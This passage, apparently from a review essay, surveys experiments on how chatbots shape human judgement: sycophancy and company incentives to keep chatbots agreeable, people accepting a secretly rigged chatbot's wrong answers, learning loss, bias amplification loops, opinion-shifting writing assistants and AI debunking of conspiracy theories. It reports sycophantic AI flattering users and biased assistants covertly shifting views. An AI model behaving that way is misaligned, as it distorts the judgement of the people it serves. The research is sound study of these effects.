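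Instructions to agree explain part of the conflict. Two of the studies tested this directly, and both the political chatbot and the decision chatbot pushed people further towards their starting view when instructed to agree. Such instructions can change what an AI model says as well as how it says it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), more sycophantic personas were less accurate when users pressed them, although they did about as well as the others on general knowledge.

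But instructions can't be the whole explanation. The default chatbot did as badly as any in the number game, and Cheng and colleagues report that the sycophantic AI in their live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial chatbots did.

A better explanation is whether users also received evidence against their view. In the decision tasks, 38% of the considerations from the ordinary chatbot opposed the user's leaning. In the number game, a default chatbot that kept offering sets that fitted the player's guess gave the player no evidence against it. Experiments that varied the facts in the political chats, the examples in the number game and the slant of the advice on decisions support this explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the balance of arguments predicted convergence better than agreement did, and that flattery predicted it least.

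The difference between beliefs and choices probably matters less than it seems. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how sure they were that the right decision was on the side they had first favoured. The ordinary chatbot did not move the two groups further apart on that measure either. They also found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but dividing $3 with a stranger is a mild moral test with little bearing on anyone's self-respect.

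Agreeable chatbots may respond worst when users ask about personal quarrels, but this is still a guess, though a reasonable one. A chatbot can correct someone's tax calculation by checking it against known rules. In a quarrel it has heard only one side, and it can help mainly by asking how things looked to the other person, which sycophantic replies tended not to do.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users expect flattery and discount it, but this is also unproven. They did see larger shifts among frequent AI users, which fits this explanation, but those people may differ in other ways. The explanation doesn't easily account for the failure of the warning labels, unless people learn to discount flattery only by experiencing it. One experiment could settle much of this by giving people with real quarrels an ordinary chatbot, a sycophantic one, a critical one or none, and measuring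 their views before and after.

### Why companies might keep chatbots agreeable

If users like agreement, a company that trains its AI on their ratings or competes for their time has a reason to make the AI agree with them. In the experiments on quarrels, people rated the replies that agreed with them 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the AI more. They also rated their chance of returning to it 13% higher.

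Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold short conversations with three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then asked which they wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, and they tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

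Many users also mistake agreement for fairness. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the chatbots that validated their views as unbiased and those that challenged their views as highly biased. A company that made its chatbot disagree more might therefore face complaints about bias, even if the chatbot's answers became more accurate. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem of sycophancy, and suggest that regulators could require companies to test AI models for it before release.

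Conlon and Schwardmann found that people like agreement only up to a point. Participants rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a marginally significant difference. The model mattered more, as participants were 5.6 points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o. They most wanted AI help with complex tasks and tasks that had a right answer, which suggests that they mostly wanted useful advice.

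These results are compatible if people like more agreement than a critic gives them but less than a flatterer does. Companies would then gain little by making chatbots more sycophantic, which fits the lack of an upward trend in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of AI models. They would also gain little by making chatbots less sycophantic, even though users may well enjoy more agreement than is good for their judgement.

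Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic and put users off. The experiments suggest that a chatbot could avoid this by staying friendly while still telling the user what the other side would say. In the quarrels, a warmer tone made no difference to how far people's judgement shifted. In the political chats, validation made people enjoy the conversation, while one-sided facts made their views more extreme.

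## Experiments on deference: whether people check the answer

A user who copies a chatbot's answer without checking it can go wrong even if she has no view for the chatbot to echo. Warnings about this tend to mix three claims: that people put less effort into a task when AI is available, that they are less skilled afterwards, and that they lose the habit of checking. Each can be true without the others. Someone who does her taxes with a calculator puts in less effort, but she may still be able to do long division, and she may still check her bank statement every month.

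### A chatbot that is secretly wrong

The Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people stop to question the first answer that occurs to them. In one of its puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The right answer is 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

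Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles of this kind, reworded because the originals are well known. Participants with AI access could ask a GPT-4o chatbot built into the survey any question. Instructions hidden from participants made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short explanation. The three experiments and a small online check involved 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts.

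| Puzzles answered correctly | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 15 when the chatbot was wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but still thinks about the result.

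Some reports of the study say that people accepted 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers, and others say 73%. Both figures are in the paper, and both count only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. The 79.8% comes from the first experiment, while the 73.2% pools all the data, including a group that was paid for right answers. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

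Neither figure measures how often the chatbot misled people. Participants consulted it on only about half the puzzles, and people working alone got more than half of them wrong anyway, presumably often with the same tempting answer. If the chatbot made a difference only where people consulted it, the drop in the first experiment implies that its wrong answers kept people from answering correctly on about 27% of those puzzles, which is still a lot but is a third of the headline figure.

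Shaw and Nave also inferred surrender from people's answers, without observing whether anyone checked what the chatbot said. A participant who had already thought of "10 cents" and then saw the chatbot agree would count as surrendering, as would one who tried to check and made a mistake.

### Deadlines, pay and trust

The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, their accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with no time limit. Among participants with the limit who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 71.3% when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. The limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice, which was about three times in four even without a limit.

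In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. Because Shaw and Nave tested pay and feedback together, it isn't clear which caused the difference.

The table shows no sign that pay and feedback protected participants from a wrong chatbot, even though they look like a remedy. Participants who had both were also much better at the puzzles on their own, so a wrong chatbot lowered their scores by about 19 points, compared with 12 for the others. Each person solved only one puzzle alone, so the difference between the two drops may be chance.

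People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers. In the pooled data, people who enjoy effortful thinking were also less likely to follow them.

Access to the chatbot also made people more overconfident. In the first experiment, people working alone were 65% confident and 46% accurate. With the chatbot, which was wrong about half the time, they were 77% confident and roughly 51% accurate. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when they received more wrong answers, and in the third experiment people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

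The puzzles required an answer, but in ordinary life people can decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people given AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they earned more for being accurate. The researchers chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong, and note that people might behave differently with an AI that is usually right.

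### When not checking is a mistake

Suppose the chatbot is right on a share $p$ of the puzzles. Using the rounded gain and loss from the first experiment, access to it neither helps nor harms when

$$25p = 15(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p = 37.5\%.$$

Based on the unrounded figures, the chatbot must be right about 36% of the time for people to break even by having it available. That threshold applies to people who consulted it about half the time and rejected some of its mistakes. Someone who copies every answer will be right exactly as often as the chatbot, so she gains only if its accuracy is higher than her own 45.8%.

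A chatbot that is usually wrong could still help people because its wrong answers were the tempting ones. Many people would have given those answers without it, so the loss was small. The break-even point also depends on how well people do by themselves. In the third experiment, it works out at about 31% for the group without pay or feedback and 53% for the group with them.

A good chatbot would easily clear any of these thresholds on puzzles like the bat and ball. Nave similarly said in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026) that it makes sense to surrender to the AI if it is right, as it often is. Even in the first experiment, where the chatbot was rigged to fail half the time, people with access to it got slightly more puzzles right than people without it.

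Instead of working alone or copying, a person can ask the chatbot and then check its answer, which for these puzzles takes a few seconds of addition. Following the chatbot was better than having no help, but people who followed it without checking missed marks they could easily have earned. Copying a reliable source is much easier to defend when checking is slow or needs expertise, as with a drug interaction.

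The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a bookkeeper gets 90% of entries right and a chatbot gets 95% right. Copying the chatbot would halve her errors, but if one in ten of its errors costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary one, the total cost of her errors would rise more than fivefold. Most experiments measure average accuracy, which doesn't account for how serious each error is.

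### What people can do once the AI is gone

The break-even point also leaves out anything a person would have learned by working out the answer herself. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, the students spent four 90-minute sessions on mathematics in autumn 2023. Some practised with their books and notes, some with a version of GPT-4 that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some with GPT Tutor, a version that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions.

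Students with the ordinary version of the chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students with only books and notes, but 17% worse on an exam taken without AI. Another version, GPT Tutor, largely removed this harm. Since the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that the harm came from how the chatbot helped. The students were learning new material, so the lower exam scores mean that they learned less, not that they lost a skill they already had.

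Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes of using AI. In their first experiment, people worked on 12 fraction problems, some with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. Those with the assistant then lost access to it without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

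Those figures exaggerate the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the group with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. A second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the other group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the other group 7%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant.

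Of the people with the assistant, 61% asked it for answers outright, and they did worst afterwards, solving 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. The two groups had done equally well before they got the assistant, but they chose how to use it and nobody was paid for right answers, so those who asked for answers may have cared less. The lower scores more likely arose because the people without AI had more practice and some of the others lost interest when the assistant was taken away. A quarter of an hour seems too short for anyone to get worse at fractions.

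AI access can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes learning about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing while writing an essay. On a test taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. About three quarters of that advantage remained a week later. Some students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

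These students spent as long on the task as those without AI, but they spent 12% less time writing and 10% more reading and searching. That probably explains much of the difference from the mathematics experiments. In mathematics practice, students learn by solving the problems, and the chatbot could solve them instead. In the essay task, it did some of the drafting, which left more time for the reading the test covered. Students who had AI explain concepts kept their gains, while those who had it write for them lost their improvement in essay quality once they no longer had access.

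Reports that AI damages the brain mostly trace back to a much smaller study. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded people's brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG) while they wrote essays. park.by's *Does the use of AI harm critical thinking?* (2026) reports that the study had 54 participants in three groups and calls the results preliminary. EDUCAUSE Review's *The Paradox of AI Assistance* (2025) reports that those using AI struggled to remember what they had written moments earlier. The article's author learned the term "cognitive debt", for a possible long-term loss of mental capacity, from the study.

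The researchers later had some groups switch between using ChatGPT and writing unaided. According to Tech Trenches' *Your Brain on Autopilot*, people who switched to writing unaided showed less brain activity than people who had written unaided throughout. The newsletter wrongly calls this "brain atrophy". EEG can't show that brain tissue has wasted away, and less activity may only mean less effort or less practice at writing such essays. The comparison is also fragile because only 18 people switched, about nine in each direction. Liu and colleagues list the study's small sample as a weakness.

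There is less evidence that people lose skills they already have. Contractor and Reyes mention an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. Its results are consistent with a loss of skill after routine use of AI. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review that concludes that relying on AI can erode particular learned skills but that basic mental abilities are probably more resilient. That seems about right, given how specific the measured losses have been.

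### Asking early or late

If AI does harm by doing the part of a task that people learn from, it should matter when in the task they use it. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and asked them to write an essay defending a decision on a civic question. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and they could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

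People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone when they had 10 minutes to work. With 30 minutes, they wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents. The extra 20 minutes substantially improved the work of people who began alone but did little for those who had the chatbot from the start. Time (2026) reports that people who started with the chatbot tended to settle on its framing too soon, while those who used it later engaged more deeply with opposing views.

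The practical advice is to think before asking the chatbot, if there is time. People who started alone benefited whether or not they got the chatbot later, so the experiment doesn't show that consulting it late is better than not consulting it at all. People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that rely on such ratings.

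### Training people to think

Schools could also teach reasoning directly. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this approach, run by Bocconi University and OpenAI with 1,053 first-year students. Some classes played a short game that taught them to explain why a cause should produce its effect and to say what would prove them wrong. Other classes played a version without these lessons. Students then had 45 minutes, with or without ChatGPT, to advise a university on selling more merchandise to its alumni.

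ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from about 2.1. Training did not raise grades, but it made students about half a standard deviation better at explaining how their ideas would work and more than 0.8 standard deviations better at saying when those ideas would fail. It also made their ideas more varied. The grading rubric gave no credit for these improvements, and answers that showed more of them tended to get lower marks. Students who had both the training and ChatGPT kept the benefits of each.

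This is encouraging, since it suggests that people don't automatically drop a reasoning skill when a chatbot is available, but the trial is a weak test of that. The researchers had told students to use what they had just learned, and the task came straight after the game. They assigned students to versions by class, and there were only 13 classes. They also planted no errors in ChatGPT's answers, so the trial can't show whether training helps people catch a wrong answer, the skill that mattered in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

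OpenAI has an interest in the result, and several of the researchers worked for the company. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) says that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT" and had to evaluate its responses. In the paper, the researchers write more cautiously that the trial did not trace how students thought, and that they cannot tell whether students learned anything from ChatGPT or just obtained better text.

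### Whether habits have changed

These experiments show that people often accept AI answers with little scrutiny and can learn less when AI does their practice for them. They don't show that anyone's habits have changed, because most of the experiments lasted under an hour, and a person who copies an answer to a puzzle they aren't paid to solve may still read the small print before signing a lease.

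The best evidence of a lasting change comes from records of how students study. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million attempts at problems on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working with a graph on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The relative drop was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

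Students may have learned less as a result. On supervised tests, the odds that college students would answer a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% would otherwise have got a question right, about 53% now would, though the true figure could be anywhere from 46% to nearly 60%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose, which is hard to explain without AI, although the data don't record who used a chatbot. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS.

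Students did their homework steadily faster over nearly three years, but when a supervisor was present, they spent as long on word problems, relative to graph problems, as they had before ChatGPT. They seem to have learned when they can get away with less effort, rather than formed a general habit or forgotten how to make the effort. The records also can't show whether the same students have become less careful about checking news or medical advice.

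In an interview with The Capitol Forum, Shaw suggested that people who see AI do well at coding, where mistakes soon show, may come to trust it on mental health, where they get little feedback and AI may be less reliable. Nave added that constant reliance could slowly weaken people's ability to judge. Their experiments did not test either idea.

Longer trials may help show whether AI use changes people's habit of checking answers. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that pools earlier studies, found no significant difference between shorter and longer interventions, but it measured learning, not whether people check what they are told. *AI Assistance and Student Problem Solving* (Kubilay and Mumcu, 2026) is a registered trial that varies when students aged 16 to 18 receive AI help and whether that help is correct, then gives them a task without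 AI help. TechDefused reports that OpenAI is running a trial over several months with nearly 20,000 Estonian students of the same age and intends to publish the findings. To detect a changed habit, the researchers would have to give those students a doubtful claim on an unrelated subject, without mentioning AI, and see who checks it.

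## Experiments on how bias and sameness spread through AI

Shaw and Nave's participants could copy a wrong answer and soon forget it. An AI model would do more lasting harm if people learned its errors and kept making them unaided, especially if developers then trained new models on those people's judgements. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tests most of these steps in experiments with 1,401 people.

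### From people to an AI model and back to people

In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants classified 53.1% of all the groups as sad. The error was already shrinking with practice, from 6.7 points in the first block of trials to less than 2 points after that.

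Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements and tested it on 300 new groups of faces. It classified 65.3% of them as sad. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate and almost unbiased, so the bias came from the human judgements.

The network amplified the bias because those judgements were also inconsistent. Participants were right only 63% of the time. If training labels are assigned at random, with 53% of them "sad", nothing in the faces helps to predict them. The best strategy is then to answer "sad" every time, which is what a network trained on labels like these did. When the labels were correct apart from a 3% bias towards "sad", the network reproduced the bias without amplifying it.

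A new group of 50 people first judged faces alone and answered "sad" 49.9% of the time, showing no overall slant. On each of 300 further trials, they answered, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. Their first answers shifted from 50.7% "sad" in the first block to 61.4% in the last. They had learned the network's bias and were applying it to new faces before seeing its answer.

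Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with people in place of the network. After studying the first group's judgements, these people classified 54.8% of new face groups as sad, not significantly more than the first group had. Two other groups of participants received a false description of their partner.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed | "Sad" first answers, first to last block |
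|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | A person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | A person | 11.3% | No significant change |

Whether people backed down depended mostly on whether they thought they were dealing with an AI. How much bias they learned depended on both that belief and how biased the answers were. People picked up a bias from human judgements labelled "AI", but not from the same judgements labelled as human.

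### Good advice, bad advice and pictures

Learning from an AI model can also make people more accurate. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. Glickman and Sharot programmed one algorithm to be always accurate and another to overestimate by about 25 points. After 30 trials with each, people's own average overestimate had risen from 0.6 points at the start to 2.7 with the biased algorithm, while their average error had fallen from 15.0 points to 13.5 with the accurate one. Both effects were larger in follow-ups where people used only one algorithm, and for longer.

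It isn't surprising that people improved with an algorithm that was always right, since it gave them the correct answers. It is more worrying that they couldn't tell how much each algorithm had affected them. They reported that the accurate one had influenced them more, although both had shifted their judgements equally relative to their starting points.

The third experiment used the popular image generator Stable Diffusion. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed white men, far above their share of the profession. Participants picked the most likely financial manager from six faces of different races and sexes. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% of the time afterward. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. Participants were tested right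 after seeing the pictures, so the shift might have faded by the next day.

AI advice can also counteract prejudice. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) had 782 people choose character traits to describe strangers from their photographs. Advice that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped than before, and advice that went against stereotypes reversed their usual bias, though it was less persuasive. It worked better when GPT-3.5 wrote a description of the person than when the traits appeared without explanation. Participants could see the advice as they chose, so the experiment measured how far they followed it, not whether they learned anything lasting.

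### What another turn of the loop might do

The face experiment is the closest to a closed loop in the laboratory because it measures the same bias in people, in an AI model trained on their answers, and in people who then use that model. But Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the answers of the people it had influenced, so they did not test whether this would make it even more biased. Those people ended up answering "sad" 61.4% of the time, which was closer to the network's 65.3% but still below it. The task was also unusual because people who see twelve faces for half a second have no reasons to weigh and no way to check their answers.

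Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, worked out what repeated retraining could do. Suppose an AI model's advice has quality $u_t$, and people who use it produce answers of quality $u_t + \delta(u_t)$. If the company trains its next model on those answers and it learns them perfectly, then

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \delta(u_t)$$

Quality rises from one version to the next when people improve on the advice ($\delta$ is positive), falls when they make it worse, and levels off where they do neither. A company that scores its AI by how well it matches staff decisions would see a perfect match whether quality was rising or falling, so it would need another source of correct answers to tell which was happening.

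To estimate $\delta$, Sühr and colleagues gave 1,408 people puzzles that involved packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. AI models of varying quality suggested solutions. People improved on many of these suggestions, and the results imply that the loop would settle at about 92% of the best possible value. Paying people for better solutions made no difference.

This result is more encouraging than the face experiment, probably because anyone can check a packing solution by adding up the values, but some people still submitted solutions worse than the AI's. The 92% figure was also calculated from single rounds and assumes that each new model copies human answers exactly. The face network exaggerated them, so a real loop could do worse where human judgements are both biased and inconsistent.

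### Writing with an assistant that has opinions

People may also pick up views from software that helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant set up to argue for one side. Those who used the assistant were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with it, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023). They also leaned further towards its side in a survey afterwards.

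A team including several of the same researchers has since repeated the experiment with newer AI models and other topics. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, covers two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people whose assistant suggested phrases in favour of testing ended nearly half a point closer to the assistant's view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect, so new information can't fully explain the shift.

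The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks beforehand and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone did not. Most users thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced. Warning them of its bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the shift. Warning labels also failed in Cheng and colleagues' follow-up on personal quarrels.

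The effect has now appeared on six topics and with several AI models, so it is unlikely to be specific to the original question. But the researchers deliberately biased these assistants, so an ordinary autocomplete tool may shift opinions by a different amount. They also measured opinions only in the short term, and they don't know what caused the shift. People may have changed their stated opinions to match what they had just written, or the assistant's arguments may have been fresh in their minds.

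It is also unclear what happens when these people then influence one another. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) placed people, AI models or an equal mix of both in small networks. Over eight rounds, the members of each network chose and revised statements on a divisive topic. The mixed networks ended up the least polarised. The researchers call this result preliminary, and it could mean that people found common ground or that they drifted towards the AI's position.

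### Better stories that are more alike

A shared assistant could narrow what a group produces even if the assistant has no slant on any issue. The best-known early evidence comes from *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings (roughly, how publishable a story was) by 9.0%. The least creative writers gained most, while the most creative gained little or nothing.

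But stories by writers with access to AI ideas were more similar to one another. On a 100-point scale, similarity rose by 0.9 points with one idea and 0.7 with five. These increases are larger than they sound, because the unaided stories spanned a range of only 8.1 points. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, since each writer does better by using AI while readers get a narrower choice of stories.

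Later experiments have partly reversed this finding. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (2025), Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues had 879 people and many copies of GPT-4o pass stories around networks for 25 rounds. Every network began with the same story about a man who has lost his key. The AI-only networks had the most varied stories at first, but these became less varied as they converged on themes such as outer space. Stories in the mixed networks grew steadily more varied and overtook those in the AI-only networks by the end. Networks of people alone had the least variety on average, because people tended to keep the original man, cat and key.

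So it matters what people would have written without AI. Doshi and Hauser's writers wrote from scratch with their own ideas, whereas Shiiku and colleagues' participants started from someone else's story and mostly stayed close to it. The mixed networks added variety, but readers rated their stories well below those of the AI-only networks.

The diversity of stories written with AI also depends on which step people do. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) split story writing into planning, drafting, reviewing and revising, with a different contributor at each step. Stories by AI alone scored higher for creativity than stories by people alone (5.10 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale) but were less diverse (0.19 against 0.53). When people did one step and AI did the rest, diversity was 0.21 if people reviewed, 0.28 if they drafted, 0.36 if they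 planned and 0.40 if they revised.

Li and colleagues favour human planning because human revision seemed to lower creativity. But the differences in creativity between these roles were not statistically significant, with only about two dozen stories per arrangement. The differences in diversity were much clearer. AI revisers mostly reworded the existing text, while people more often cut or changed parts of the plot. A person who only comments on an AI draft therefore adds little variety, even though she may feel involved.

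Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, found the usual trade-off between quality and diversity with newer AI models. As more people used the same model, average quality rose and diversity generally fell, most steeply if they copied its answers. But when the AI only supplied ideas and people wrote the final text, scientific hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and stories were only slightly less varied than those of people working alone. Using five AI models with a range of personas also preserved more variety in most arrangements. The researchers simulated the spread of AI by mixing answers from separate groups, so they did not observe people choosing whether to use it.

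### How a group can lose when every member improves

Nguyen and colleagues measure diversity as the average difference between two randomly chosen answers. If a share $x$ of the group uses AI, it is

$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_{\text{alone}} + x^2 D_{\text{AI}} + 2x(1-x)\, D_{\text{between}}$$

The three terms cover pairs in which neither person uses AI, both do, or only one does. Suppose a large group's unaided answers are spread evenly over five ideas, so two random people differ 80% of the time. An AI model then gives every user the same sixth idea, which is better than the other five. If a sixth of the group adopts it, the rate rises to 83%, because the group now has six equally common ideas. It falls to 70% if half adopt it and to zero if everyone does. Everyone then has a better answer, but the group has lost its original five ideas.

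This loss doesn't matter when a group needs one good answer and can tell which is best, because it can drop the other five. Variety is more valuable when nobody knows which answer is right and the group has to pool its members' judgements.

Suppose a hundred people estimate the cost of a bridge, and each is typically wrong by 10 million dollars. If their errors are independent, high and low guesses mostly cancel out, and the average of all hundred is typically wrong by only 1 million. Now they all consult the same AI model, and each person's typical error halves to 5 million. But part of that error comes from the AI and is the same for everyone. If $s$ is the shared part, $o$ is each person's own part and $n$ is the number of people, the typical error of the average is

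$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{o^2}{n}}$$

With a shared error of 4 million and an individual error of 3 million, each person's typical error is $\sqrt{4^2+3^2} = 5$ million, half what it was before. Averaging the estimates removes almost all of the individual error but none of the shared error, so the group's typical error is about 4 million, four times what it was before.

With these numbers, the AI would improve the estimate of a group of five or fewer and worsen that of a larger group. The result also depends on people's errors being independent before they use the AI, which is rare among people who read the same news. If the hundred people already shared an error of 5 million, the AI would improve the group's estimate as well as each member's. An AI model with a small enough error would be more accurate than even a large crowd with independent errors.

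The experiments on stories don't measure errors, so they can't show how often AI harms pooled judgements in this way. The face experiment is more relevant, because the network pushed its users' errors in the same direction, and averaging more of their answers would not have removed the bias. A group can protect itself by having members write down their own estimates before anyone consults the AI, and then pooling those estimates.

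## Experiments in which AI corrects beliefs or helps groups reason

The best evidence that AI can make people's beliefs more accurate comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. Correcting these theories usually has modest effects, and many psychologists took this to mean that believers don't care much about evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) proposed instead that believers rarely see evidence that addresses their own reasons for believing.

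Researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then gave the model some participants' reasons and told it to argue against their theories over three rounds of messages. The other participants chatted with it about a neutral topic. The conversations took about eight minutes.

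In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the comparison group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. In the first, 27% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the comparison group. The debunking group's belief had not risen significantly when the researchers asked again ten days and two months later. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview.

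In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers themselves had reported inconsistencies in how they screened participants. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 people, in which belief still fell by about 20%. The figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points predate that correction. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments.

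The original team ran many of the follow-up studies, and its list of its own work, *Human-AI dialogue research*, includes conversations about climate change and vaccination. One of these studies, *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, also found that people who had disliked Jews became more favourable towards them. A separate team in the Netherlands and Germany, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), tested chatbots on conspiracy theories about COVID-19. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports that belief fell 7.9 points relative to a comparison group, less than in the original experiments but still a substantial drop for a health belief.

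### Facts or manner

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether a chatbot wins people over by being patient and polite, changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| Answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
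| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to use no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts differed clearly from the original. Its answers still called the theory false but relied on analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11.

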